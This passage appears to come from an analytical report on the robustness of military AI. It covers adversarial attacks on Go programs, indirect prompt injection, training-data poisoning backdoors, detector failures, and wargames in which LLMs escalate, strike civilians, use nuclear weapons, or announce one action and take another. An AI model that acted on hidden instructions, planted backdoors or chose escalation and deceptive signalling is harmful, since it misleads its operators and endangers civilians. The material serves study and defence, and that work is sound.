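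Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players who understood its strategy did better, and they also beat FineArt, a program whose code is not public. An enemy may be able to practise on a public system and use what it learns against a secret one. That is a particular worry for the Pentagon because GenAI.mil offers versions of models that are also available to the public.

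### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by having it practise on positions that contained the ring. The old attacker soon lost almost every game. But after more training, the attacker found a variant of the trick and won 47% of its games against a repaired version of KataGo, which again examined about 4,000 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own extra practice, which had continued. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which concentrates on local patterns, with a transformer, the design behind LLMs.

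| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The 91% win rate came from a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The attackers also needed little computing. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much as the program it beat, although it won only 4% once that program examined 4,096 positions per move.

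The defences made attacks harder, and all worked well against attacks the program had already seen. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The researchers think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but in a war an army may not learn about an attack until it succeeds.

Later work has not settled whether a better network design would help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined KataGo's type of network with a transformer. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the old attacker beat a conventional network in 70% of games and the combined network in 24%. But they did not train a new attacker against their design, and new attackers broke the earlier defences.

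The problem also appears in games other than Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes attacks on programs that had learned simplified poker and other games by self-play. The attacker removed some of a program's available moves, much as a minefield closes a road. In one family of poker games, its advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in the smallest game to 4.8 times in the largest. Extra training did not let the programs recover. These games are tiny compared with Go, and few enemies could control a commander's options so precisely.

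### What the Go results imply

The Go program KataGo could beat any professional and still lose to a bad player who knew its weakness. An AI that planned campaigns better than any general might likewise lose to a mediocre opponent who had found one of its weaknesses. This supports the skeptics' warning that a system's excellent record against ordinary opponents is not enough reason to give it command of an army.

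The same results weaken the inference that a system is far from advanced because it is easy to fool. Someone who knew in 2015 that Go programs would have a weakness this serious might have concluded that they were decades away from beating a top professional, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Skeptics can still use the Go experiments to argue that robustness will come slowly. KataGo's developers knew about the ring for about a year and a half and trained against it, but did not eliminate the weakness. KataGo was a small project by the standards of a large AI company, and its training has continued, so current versions may do better. But Go should be one of the easier places to solve the problem, because it has fixed rules and few legal moves, and a program can play itself millions of times.

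One advantage an LLM has over KataGo is that people can warn it in words. A Go teacher can explain the ring to a beginner in a minute, whereas KataGo needed a great many practice games and still did not learn to counter it in general. An officer could tell an LLM that the enemy has started painting its tanks, but the enemy can also write to the LLM to mislead it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

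A job applicant who hides "rank this CV first" in white text is using what security engineers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into something the AI system will read, without having access to the system itself. If the system can also send messages or run software, the attacker may be able to make it do so.

Older software had a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a web form and the database carried it out. Engineers fixed it by making databases treat whatever users type as data, never as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may not allow a similar fix, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". An LLM receives its owner's instructions and any document it reads as one stream of text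 and predicts what comes next, so it has no built-in boundary between the two.

Developers can train models to prioritize their owners' instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. David C thinks such measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it, and he puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the LLM can do. He recommends that an LLM reading someone's text should have no more power than that person has. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he says, the job may not suit an LLM.

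That rule would be very restrictive in war. An LLM that schedules repairs from an army's own records could keep most of its powers. One that reads intercepted messages, captured documents or an enemy's social media could be given only the powers an enemy would be given, which are none. It could still write a summary for an officer, but it could not move troops on the strength of what it had read, which a strategic agent would have to do.

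The officer is not complete protection either, because an agent can be hijacked without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to do this to agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Gray Swan, the security company that organised the competition with government institutes and AI companies, has an interest in the subject. The result does not mean that hijacking is easy, since a model would count as hijacked even if only one in many thousands of attempts succeeded.

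In war, an enemy's attack may succeed even if each attempt has a low chance of working. Suppose a planted instruction works one time in 100, and the enemy puts it in 500 documents that the system reads. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is over 99%.

The organisers gave the attacks to the companies whose models they had tested, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper about the competition. The companies can train newer models to resist those attacks, much as KataGo was trained on the ring. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, warns that tests have to keep changing because a system that resists known attacks may still be fooled by new ones.

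### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also plant documents in a model's training text before the model is trained. The aim may be to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger, so ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training text. This would make larger models safer, because they learn from more text. If the attacker had to control one document in a million, for example, they would need 1,000 documents to poison a model trained on a billion, and 10,000 for a model trained on ten billion.

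In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models of different sizes on text that contained poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), although the largest models learned from far more clean text. The number needed also stayed nearly constant when the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a particular job. An army that adapts a commercial model using its own files would have to protect those files as well.

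The main backdoor in these experiments only made the model produce gibberish. Teaching a model to misjudge one country's ships while behaving normally otherwise might be harder. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for them. An attacker also has to plant the documents before training, without knowing how the developers will filter the text or what later training will erase. This gives developers time to look for the poison, which they would not have if a hidden instruction arrived during a battle.

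### What the Pentagon's research agency has tried

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has run two programmes on deceiving AI. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) illustrated the problem with an altered stop sign. A person could still read it easily, but a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences worked against particular attacks their designers had in mind, and GARD was supposed to develop more general ones.

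GARD's results were more modest than its name suggests. DARPA (2021) described a testbed called Armory, where researchers can test defences against known attacks under varied conditions, and a software library that GARD had adopted from outside and was improving. In March 2024 DARPA handed technology from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Such tools help engineers find weaknesses, but they can't guarantee that an enemy won't find others.

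The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), studies how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated them with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings, so the results may not show how well the attacks would work in a real operation. This is a fair criticism of the skeptics' evidence. A paint pattern that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail on a tank that is muddy, distant and partly behind a tree.

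DARPA's SABER programme is to create a team that attacks the military's own AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft, concentrating on those it could field within one to three years. When DARPA announced the programme, it knew of no way to assess such systems under operational conditions, according to *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reports that the plan called for four months of preparation and then nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

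BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026). DARPA does not seem to have published any results from the exercises. Even good results would be little evidence about LLMs as strategists, because the programme excludes LLMs, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It covers systems that sort what they sense into categories, such as "tank" and "lorry".

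### A rival's systems have the same weakness

One reply to the skeptics is that China's AI can be fooled too, so the United States would lose nothing by using its own. Rival systems probably share weaknesses. The Go trick worked on programs from several developers, and The Decoder, reporting on an earlier hijacking competition, says that attacks on one LLM usually work on others. The models in that competition are now old, but companies still build LLMs in broadly similar ways.

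Even when both sides share a weakness, the side that relies more on AI has more to lose, and the side that finds the weakness first can use it first. If two armies could listen in on each other's radios, each would be unwise to discuss its plans over them, even if the other did.

The reply works better as an argument against despair. An army that fields imperfect AI may face an enemy whose AI is also flawed, and it can exploit those flaws. That is a reason to study attacks and to keep people able to fight without the machines, but it does not make a strategic agent safe to put in charge if an enemy can fool it.

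### Human commanders are deceived too

Human generals are also sometimes easy to fool, but nobody concludes that armies should do without them. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, using dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

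Still, that deception took months and a large organisation, and the Allies could not have used it again the next year. A trick that works on an AI may be easy to repeat against every copy until somebody retrains the model. Generals differ, so a ruse that fools one may make another suspicious. But engineers can correct every copy of a model at once, while armies have to teach each new generation of officers about old ruses, and some of those officers still fall for them.

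A fair comparison would give the same deceivers the same money and time to try to fool a headquarters run by officers, one run by AI, and one where officers use AI. It would measure how much damage the best deception did, how much money and time it took to detect, and whether it worked a second time. Tseng and colleagues included two similar standards in their tests of Go programs. They asked whether an attacker could make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid, and how much computing it took to train a successful attacker. None of their defended programs was as robust as a human by the first standard. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test with military officers.

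In a comparison of how easily machines and generals are fooled, the attacker's practice would be the hardest thing to make fair. The Go attackers played a copy of KataGo repeatedly until they found an attack that worked, and nobody can do that to a general. Allowing such practice would be reasonable if a real enemy could steal the model or rent a similar one, as it could with many commercial LLMs. If the enemy could neither copy nor approximate the system, unlimited practice would make the machine look easier to fool than it would be in a war.

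## Whether AI works in conditions it was not trained for

Snow or a new camera angle can make an army's AI fail even when no enemy is trying to fool it. Skeptics argue that war is full of such changes, so an AI that can handle only what it has seen before could not be trusted to command. They usually cite cases involving narrow image-recognition programs from before 2025. The strongest evidence against the skeptics' argument is that in 2026 an LLM became very good at working out the rules of unfamiliar games.

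### What an average hides

Suppose a detector correctly identifies 95% of pictures taken in clear weather but only 30% of those taken in snow. Its developers test it on 1,000 pictures, 50 of them snowy. It gets about 902 of the 950 clear pictures and 15 of the snowy ones right, so the developers report an accuracy of about 92%.

The army then takes the detector on a winter campaign in which 60% of the pictures show snow. Its accuracy there is

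0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 30% = 56%

Nothing in the model has changed. The developers' 92% was correct for their mixture of weather, and the campaign had a different mixture.

A commander who knew both original figures could have worked out the 56% from a weather forecast, which is a good reason to ask for a separate score for each condition. But with only 50 snowy pictures, the 30% estimate could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. The scores also cover only the conditions developers think of. If none of them thinks of snow, the test contains no snowy pictures and the detector scores 95%.

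Once developers know that a detector works poorly in snow, they can collect snowy pictures and train it on them, which will probably help a lot. They can't do that in advance for a vehicle or decoy that first appears during the war.

### The detectors that skeptics cite

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental target-recognition program that worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25% of the time.

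The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, though people often repeat it as if it were an earlier test score. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the Air Force official who described the test, had called the program "confidently wrong", Military Times reported in 2026.

The figures from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone and satellite images with AI, are also old. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Maven was about 24 points behind the soldiers even without snow, so unfamiliar weather explains only part of its errors. The comparison doesn't include a score for soldiers in snow, who would probably do worse too, since a white tank in a white field is hard to see.

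In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how eight marines approached a detector without being detected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held fir branches and pretended to be a tree. Scharre explained that the detector had learned to detect people walking, according to Business Insider, which could not determine when the experiment took place. The experiment was part of DARPA's Squad X programme, and the marines needed only a day to find their tricks, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

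The marines deliberately deceived the machine, and to do so they only had to guess what its training pictures lacked. Unlike the Go attackers, they did not need to practise against a copy of their target. An enemy who knows roughly how an army trained its detector can make the same kind of guess.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of these three tests on a newer system. The nearest recent figure for detection in the field is in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, where a Ukrainian drone developer said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of camouflaged targets. This is one developer's estimate, and human operators miss camouflaged targets too, but the developer's products are used in a war. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone has a human operator make the final decision to strike.

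The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes newer Air Force tests of AI for targeting. They did not repeat the 2021 recognition test, so we can't use them to measure how much recognition has improved since then.

Civilian research provides good evidence that broader training makes image recognition less brittle. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared two programs that were both 76% accurate on a standard collection of photographs. One had learned from that collection, and the other, CLIP, from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the first program got 25% right and CLIP got 60%.

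CLIP's training data probably included many sketches, so they were much more familiar to it. A detector trained as broadly as CLIP might have recognised a marine under a box. But the internet contains few infrared pictures of a new Chinese missile launcher, and an army may have no pictures to train its detector on until the launcher is in use.

### Anduril's drone boats

Autonomous weapons also fail for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar conditions. In a May 2025 exercise, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence start-up Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a possible hazard to other vessels. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them to shore.

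The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) made the failure public in November. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely, but its own follow-up report was unusually critical, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that reproduces part of the newspaper's account. The report included warnings from four sailors and accused company representatives of misguiding the military.

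The press also reported crashes of Anduril's aircraft. An Altius drone fell 2.4 kilometres over a base in Florida, another went into a spiral and crashed, and a Ghost X helicopter drone came down in Germany in January 2025. Anduril replied that failed tests are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. It has supplied hundreds of drones to Ukraine since 2022, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The reply is reasonable, because a company that never fails a test is probably not testing hard enough, but the number of drones delivered doesn't measure how often they fail.

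Engineers could test whether the boats had failed to generalise by repeating the launch in conditions the software had handled before. If the boats stopped again, the cause would be an ordinary fault. If they stopped only in an unusual swell, or near a type of ship the software had never encountered, the cause would be distribution shift. The published accounts do not mention any unfamiliar conditions like these. Boats rejecting their inputs sounds more like programs failing to exchange commands properly, and the aircraft could have crashed for mechanical reasons.

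Other companies' boats have had similar trouble. A Reuters report from August 2025, carried by Taiwan News, described setbacks in the Navy's tests with boats from Saronic and BlackSea, including a software glitch that left one boat stalled.

All this counts against the claim that autonomous boats are ready for war. But it is weak evidence that AI can't cope with new situations, because a program without AI can also reject its inputs. Idling is also safer, at least in an exercise, than continuing to give confident answers, as the Air Force program did.

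### The school in Minab

The American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is often cited as a failure of military AI. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. According to Just Security, a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and it had public entrances, a painted sports field and walls decorated in blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still listed the building as part of the base.

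The false description was already in the database, so this was not a case of a detector mistaking an unfamiliar building for a barracks. The error resembles distribution shift in one way, since the site had changed after somebody recorded what it was. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late.

The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the inquiry's report. In October, officials intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past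 November midterms*.

The officials said that small failures had accumulated. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, prepared the targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combines more than 150 kinds of data and cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The school was entered under its old classification and was recommended as a target for the first day.

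This system shares a name with the image-recognition project in the 2024 figures, but those figures measured how well software could spot a tank. They are not evidence about Minab, because the school was a fixed site on a list and nobody had to spot it.

The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Bloomberg could not find out why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because staff trusted the software to do something it may never have been meant to do.

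CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, officials ignored the software's warnings rather than trusting it too much. Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or programs, but only the unreleased report could confirm that.

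It is also unclear whether AI proposed the school as a target or only ranked a site that people had already listed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI decided by itself to attack a school. David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, gave his opinion that a human decided with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*.

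The reports agree that the classification was wrong before any AI used it. Removing Maven would not have corrected it, though a slower process might have given somebody time to check a recent photograph. Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, whose staff used to make such checks, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials said nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site, and it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

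More AI might have helped. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, and an internet search could have revealed the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. No published figures show how many it misses. The people most likely to overlook an outdated entry may also be the most likely to assume the function will find it.

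### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out a new situation for itself, which no system in the cases above was trying to do. It uses turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

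The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The foundation also counts how many actions a player takes, so a machine that presses every button until something happens will score badly.

In March 2026 the best score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the different harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for basing its talk of an AGI era on the higher score.

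The 62.7% is the right score to compare with March. The 99.9% may be more informative for an army, which would buy a whole system and could use whichever harness worked best. The gap between the two scores should still worry a buyer. Even on the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Someone who changed that setting to save money could lose most of the system's ability to handle new situations.

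The low scores of earlier models may also have been partly due to their set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Its original score partly reflected limits on its memory, so a skeptic could not take it as proof that the model was unable to learn a new game.

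With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could solve the games would need far more exploration than people do.

This is a problem for Hunter and Bowen's claim that machine learning cannot form the best explanation from sparse evidence, because working out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves looks a lot like doing that. They could answer that the games were more familiar to Astra than they seem. ARC Prize lets anyone play some of them, so by September Astra's developers could have trained it on many similar games, though the hidden games used for scoring would still have been new to it.

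The games are also much more forgiving than war. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, and that their goals are closed-ended. Feedback is sparse but clear, because a player who reaches the goal finishes the level. Mistakes kill nobody, and a player can try the same maze again, though wasted actions lower the score.

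The maze would be more like a war if the guards changed their patrols once the player had slipped past them, and if some of the guards on the screen did not exist. The player would also get only one attempt, and the message that he had won would arrive months later and might be wrong. Astra might do well at such a game, but its score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that it would.

False information is probably the most important of these differences. The standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve each game, and what it shows is true. A strategic agent would learn about the battlefield partly from detectors like the one in the snow. If they missed 70% of the enemy's tanks, the agent could plan well, but for an army less than a third of the real size. A good officer who saw tracks in the snow but no tanks might become suspicious. An LLM might too, but a game that always shows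 accurate information can't test whether it would.

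## How language models perform in wargames and military planning

Wargames resemble war more closely than ARC Prize's mazes do, because players must plan with incomplete information against opponents who want to beat them. Researchers and the US military have run many such games with LLMs since 2024. The models can plan quickly and reason about what an opponent intends. They also make mistakes that a competent staff officer would notice, and their choices can change greatly with the game's setup.

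### The Donovan wargame

In late May 2025, wargamers at the US Army War College used Donovan, an LLM-based planning assistant, in a week-long game at the secret classification level. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe several basic faults. Donovan guessed unit movement times from its data instead of calculating them. It could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also retained little from earlier rounds unless people managed its memory.

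Wilcox and Pfaff concluded that generative AI "in its current form" is ill-suited to improving senior leaders' thinking about strategy. They compare the technology to the tank and the aeroplane, which some officers underused and others oversold until armies had experimented enough to learn what each was good for.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes different problems in two War College exercises that July. In the first, army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's initial recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students settled on. Nobody in the group considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it.

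In the second, a team planning a campaign in the Pacific asked Donovan for ideas early in the game. Its plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have. The players noticed this about thirty minutes in, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf admit that this evidence is anecdotal. They take Donovan's failure to mention Taiwan as proof that LLMs cannot reason by abduction, but the students can reason that way and they missed Taiwan too. The lead facilitator had noticed students leaving it out ever since it became less prominent in the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the exercise shows that Donovan did not raise it unprompted. Asking Donovan what the group had overlooked would have better tested whether it could identify the omission.

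### What a calculator, a map and a memory would fix

Suppose 60 vehicles have to drive 120 kilometres in a column, 100 metres apart, at 30 kilometres an hour. The first vehicle arrives after four hours and the last about 12 minutes later. An LLM that answers without calculating may produce an estimate of three hours or six. One that uses a calculator will produce the right answer if it enters the right numbers.

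A map tool would supply some of those numbers, such as the distance by road instead of in a straight line, and it could show that a bridge on the route is too weak for tanks. A stored record of the game would stop the model from using a bridge that the enemy destroyed two rounds earlier. A simple program could have compared the Pacific plan with a list of available forces and found the shortage before the team adopted the plan.

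Commercial systems already have versions of these tools. ChatGPT has been able to write and run code for calculations since 2023, and the software around GPT-6 Astra in the ARC tests let it carry notes from one turn to the next. In the July campaign game, Donovan was running GPT-4o, which could use a calculator when its surrounding software offered one. The guessed movement times were therefore largely due to how Donovan was built and are poor evidence of what LLMs can do. GPT-4o is also far behind the newest models.

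It is less clear what military users have now. Wilcox and Pfaff explain that the programme paying for Donovan could buy licences but not fund repairs, so Donovan's performance did not improve after the game. A contract can therefore keep a fault in the field for years even when engineers know how to fix it. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* reports that researchers want to combine LLMs with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, because a rule gives the same answer every time.

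None of these tools would have prompted the students to think about Taiwan or stopped a player from deferring to a machine after seeing that it was wrong.

Other users are more positive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in a November 2025 wargame at the Army's staff college, AI sped up the work and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. That benefit to students is plausible, and these tasks are much less demanding than strategy. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that such tools are now mature enough for wide use within limits. The company makes one of these tools, Donovan, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also complains that military pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide the armed forces.

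### The Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force made some of the missing comparisons in 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH. People and AI tools worked on the same kinds of battle-management problem, though some of the tools may not have been LLMs.

In the second experiment, the task was to plan strikes on a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Breaking Defense (2025), which first reported the figures, calculated that the AI was about 400 times as fast per plan. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said not all of its plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather.

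The official press release was more positive than the general's remarks, a contrast The War Zone noted. In the release, a colonel said that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical". The Department of War said that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That suggests that some of the errors had a common cause and would be easy to fix, although the higher figure was an estimate.

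Subtle errors reduce the AI's speed advantage because somebody has to look for them. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the job takes about ten minutes instead of eight seconds. The staff took a little over five minutes per plan, so even if their plans needed no checking, the AI would be about five times as fast, which is still a large gain but far less than 400 times.

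AI did best in the third experiment. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid, and that machines were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Human plans took about 19 minutes, and 48% of them were valid, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The team saw no hallucinations.

Ohlund warned against reading too much into the human score, because the organisers had deliberately given the operators a complicated and unfamiliar problem. They would presumably have done better at their usual work. But staff officers in a real war may also face unfamiliar problems, and this is one of the few trials to show how often people fail at the task they might hand over to AI. The result is evidence against skeptics who assume that people do this task dependably.

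The operators also grew more confident in the AI as the experiment went on, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. That confidence was justified if the tool was right 97% of the time, but the same officers might be just as confident next year in one that was right 70% of the time.

In the second DASH experiment, the planners received their targets in advance, which left a problem with clear goals and many combinations to search. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected machines to do well at such problems. The DASH planners did not choose the war's aims or decide whether to strike, so the results support using AI on a planning staff but provide little evidence about whether AI could act as a strategic agent.

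### From escalation scores to civilian targets

Academic studies come closer to strategy by letting models decide what a country should do. The early studies, from 2024, used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues had LLMs run eight fictional nations through a series of crises and scored how violent their actions became. Several models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The LLMs and the experts broadly agreed, but the LLMs were more aggressive and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

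In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI published a benchmark with 400 expert-written scenarios. It tested models from 2024 on single decisions about issues such as escalation, alliances and humanitarian intervention. The models differed in how readily they escalated, and they often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The benchmark records the models' preferences but does not grade them as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a model that prefers sanctions to an air strike is being prudent or too weak in a given scenario.

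*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often models chose to attack civilians. Drinkall adapted the method of Rivera and colleagues and ran 30 simulations with each of three models. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could take up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomatic messages to bombing a hospital.

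| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth |

The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty estimate based on past attacks. The average estimate for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing only the opening moves would have made the models seem safer than they were.

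Civilian strikes were rare as a share of all actions. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns take 252 actions in total, so even Llama chose a civilian target in only about one of every 70 actions if its nations used them all. But a strategic agent would make many decisions in a war, so a fault that appears once in 70 decisions will probably appear in most wars.

Drinkall says that his menu of actions may have encouraged violence, since 15 of the 30 were strikes. A real staff would not normally include an attack on a refugee camp among the options. He also did not have officers play the same game. Officers would presumably almost never attack a hospital deliberately. But the models attacked bridges and power stations, which can be lawful targets, far more often than hospitals, and he could not compare those choices with what officers would do.

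### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do, and then what it would actually do, which could be different.

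Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a player's action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and the opponent could not tell it was unintended.

The models handled much of this with skill. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further once the crisis turned nuclear. The models also described each other's habits fairly accurately, but all three were quick to use nuclear weapons.

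| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic nuclear attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war is misleading because both cases came from the accident rule, after the model had chosen other extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender.

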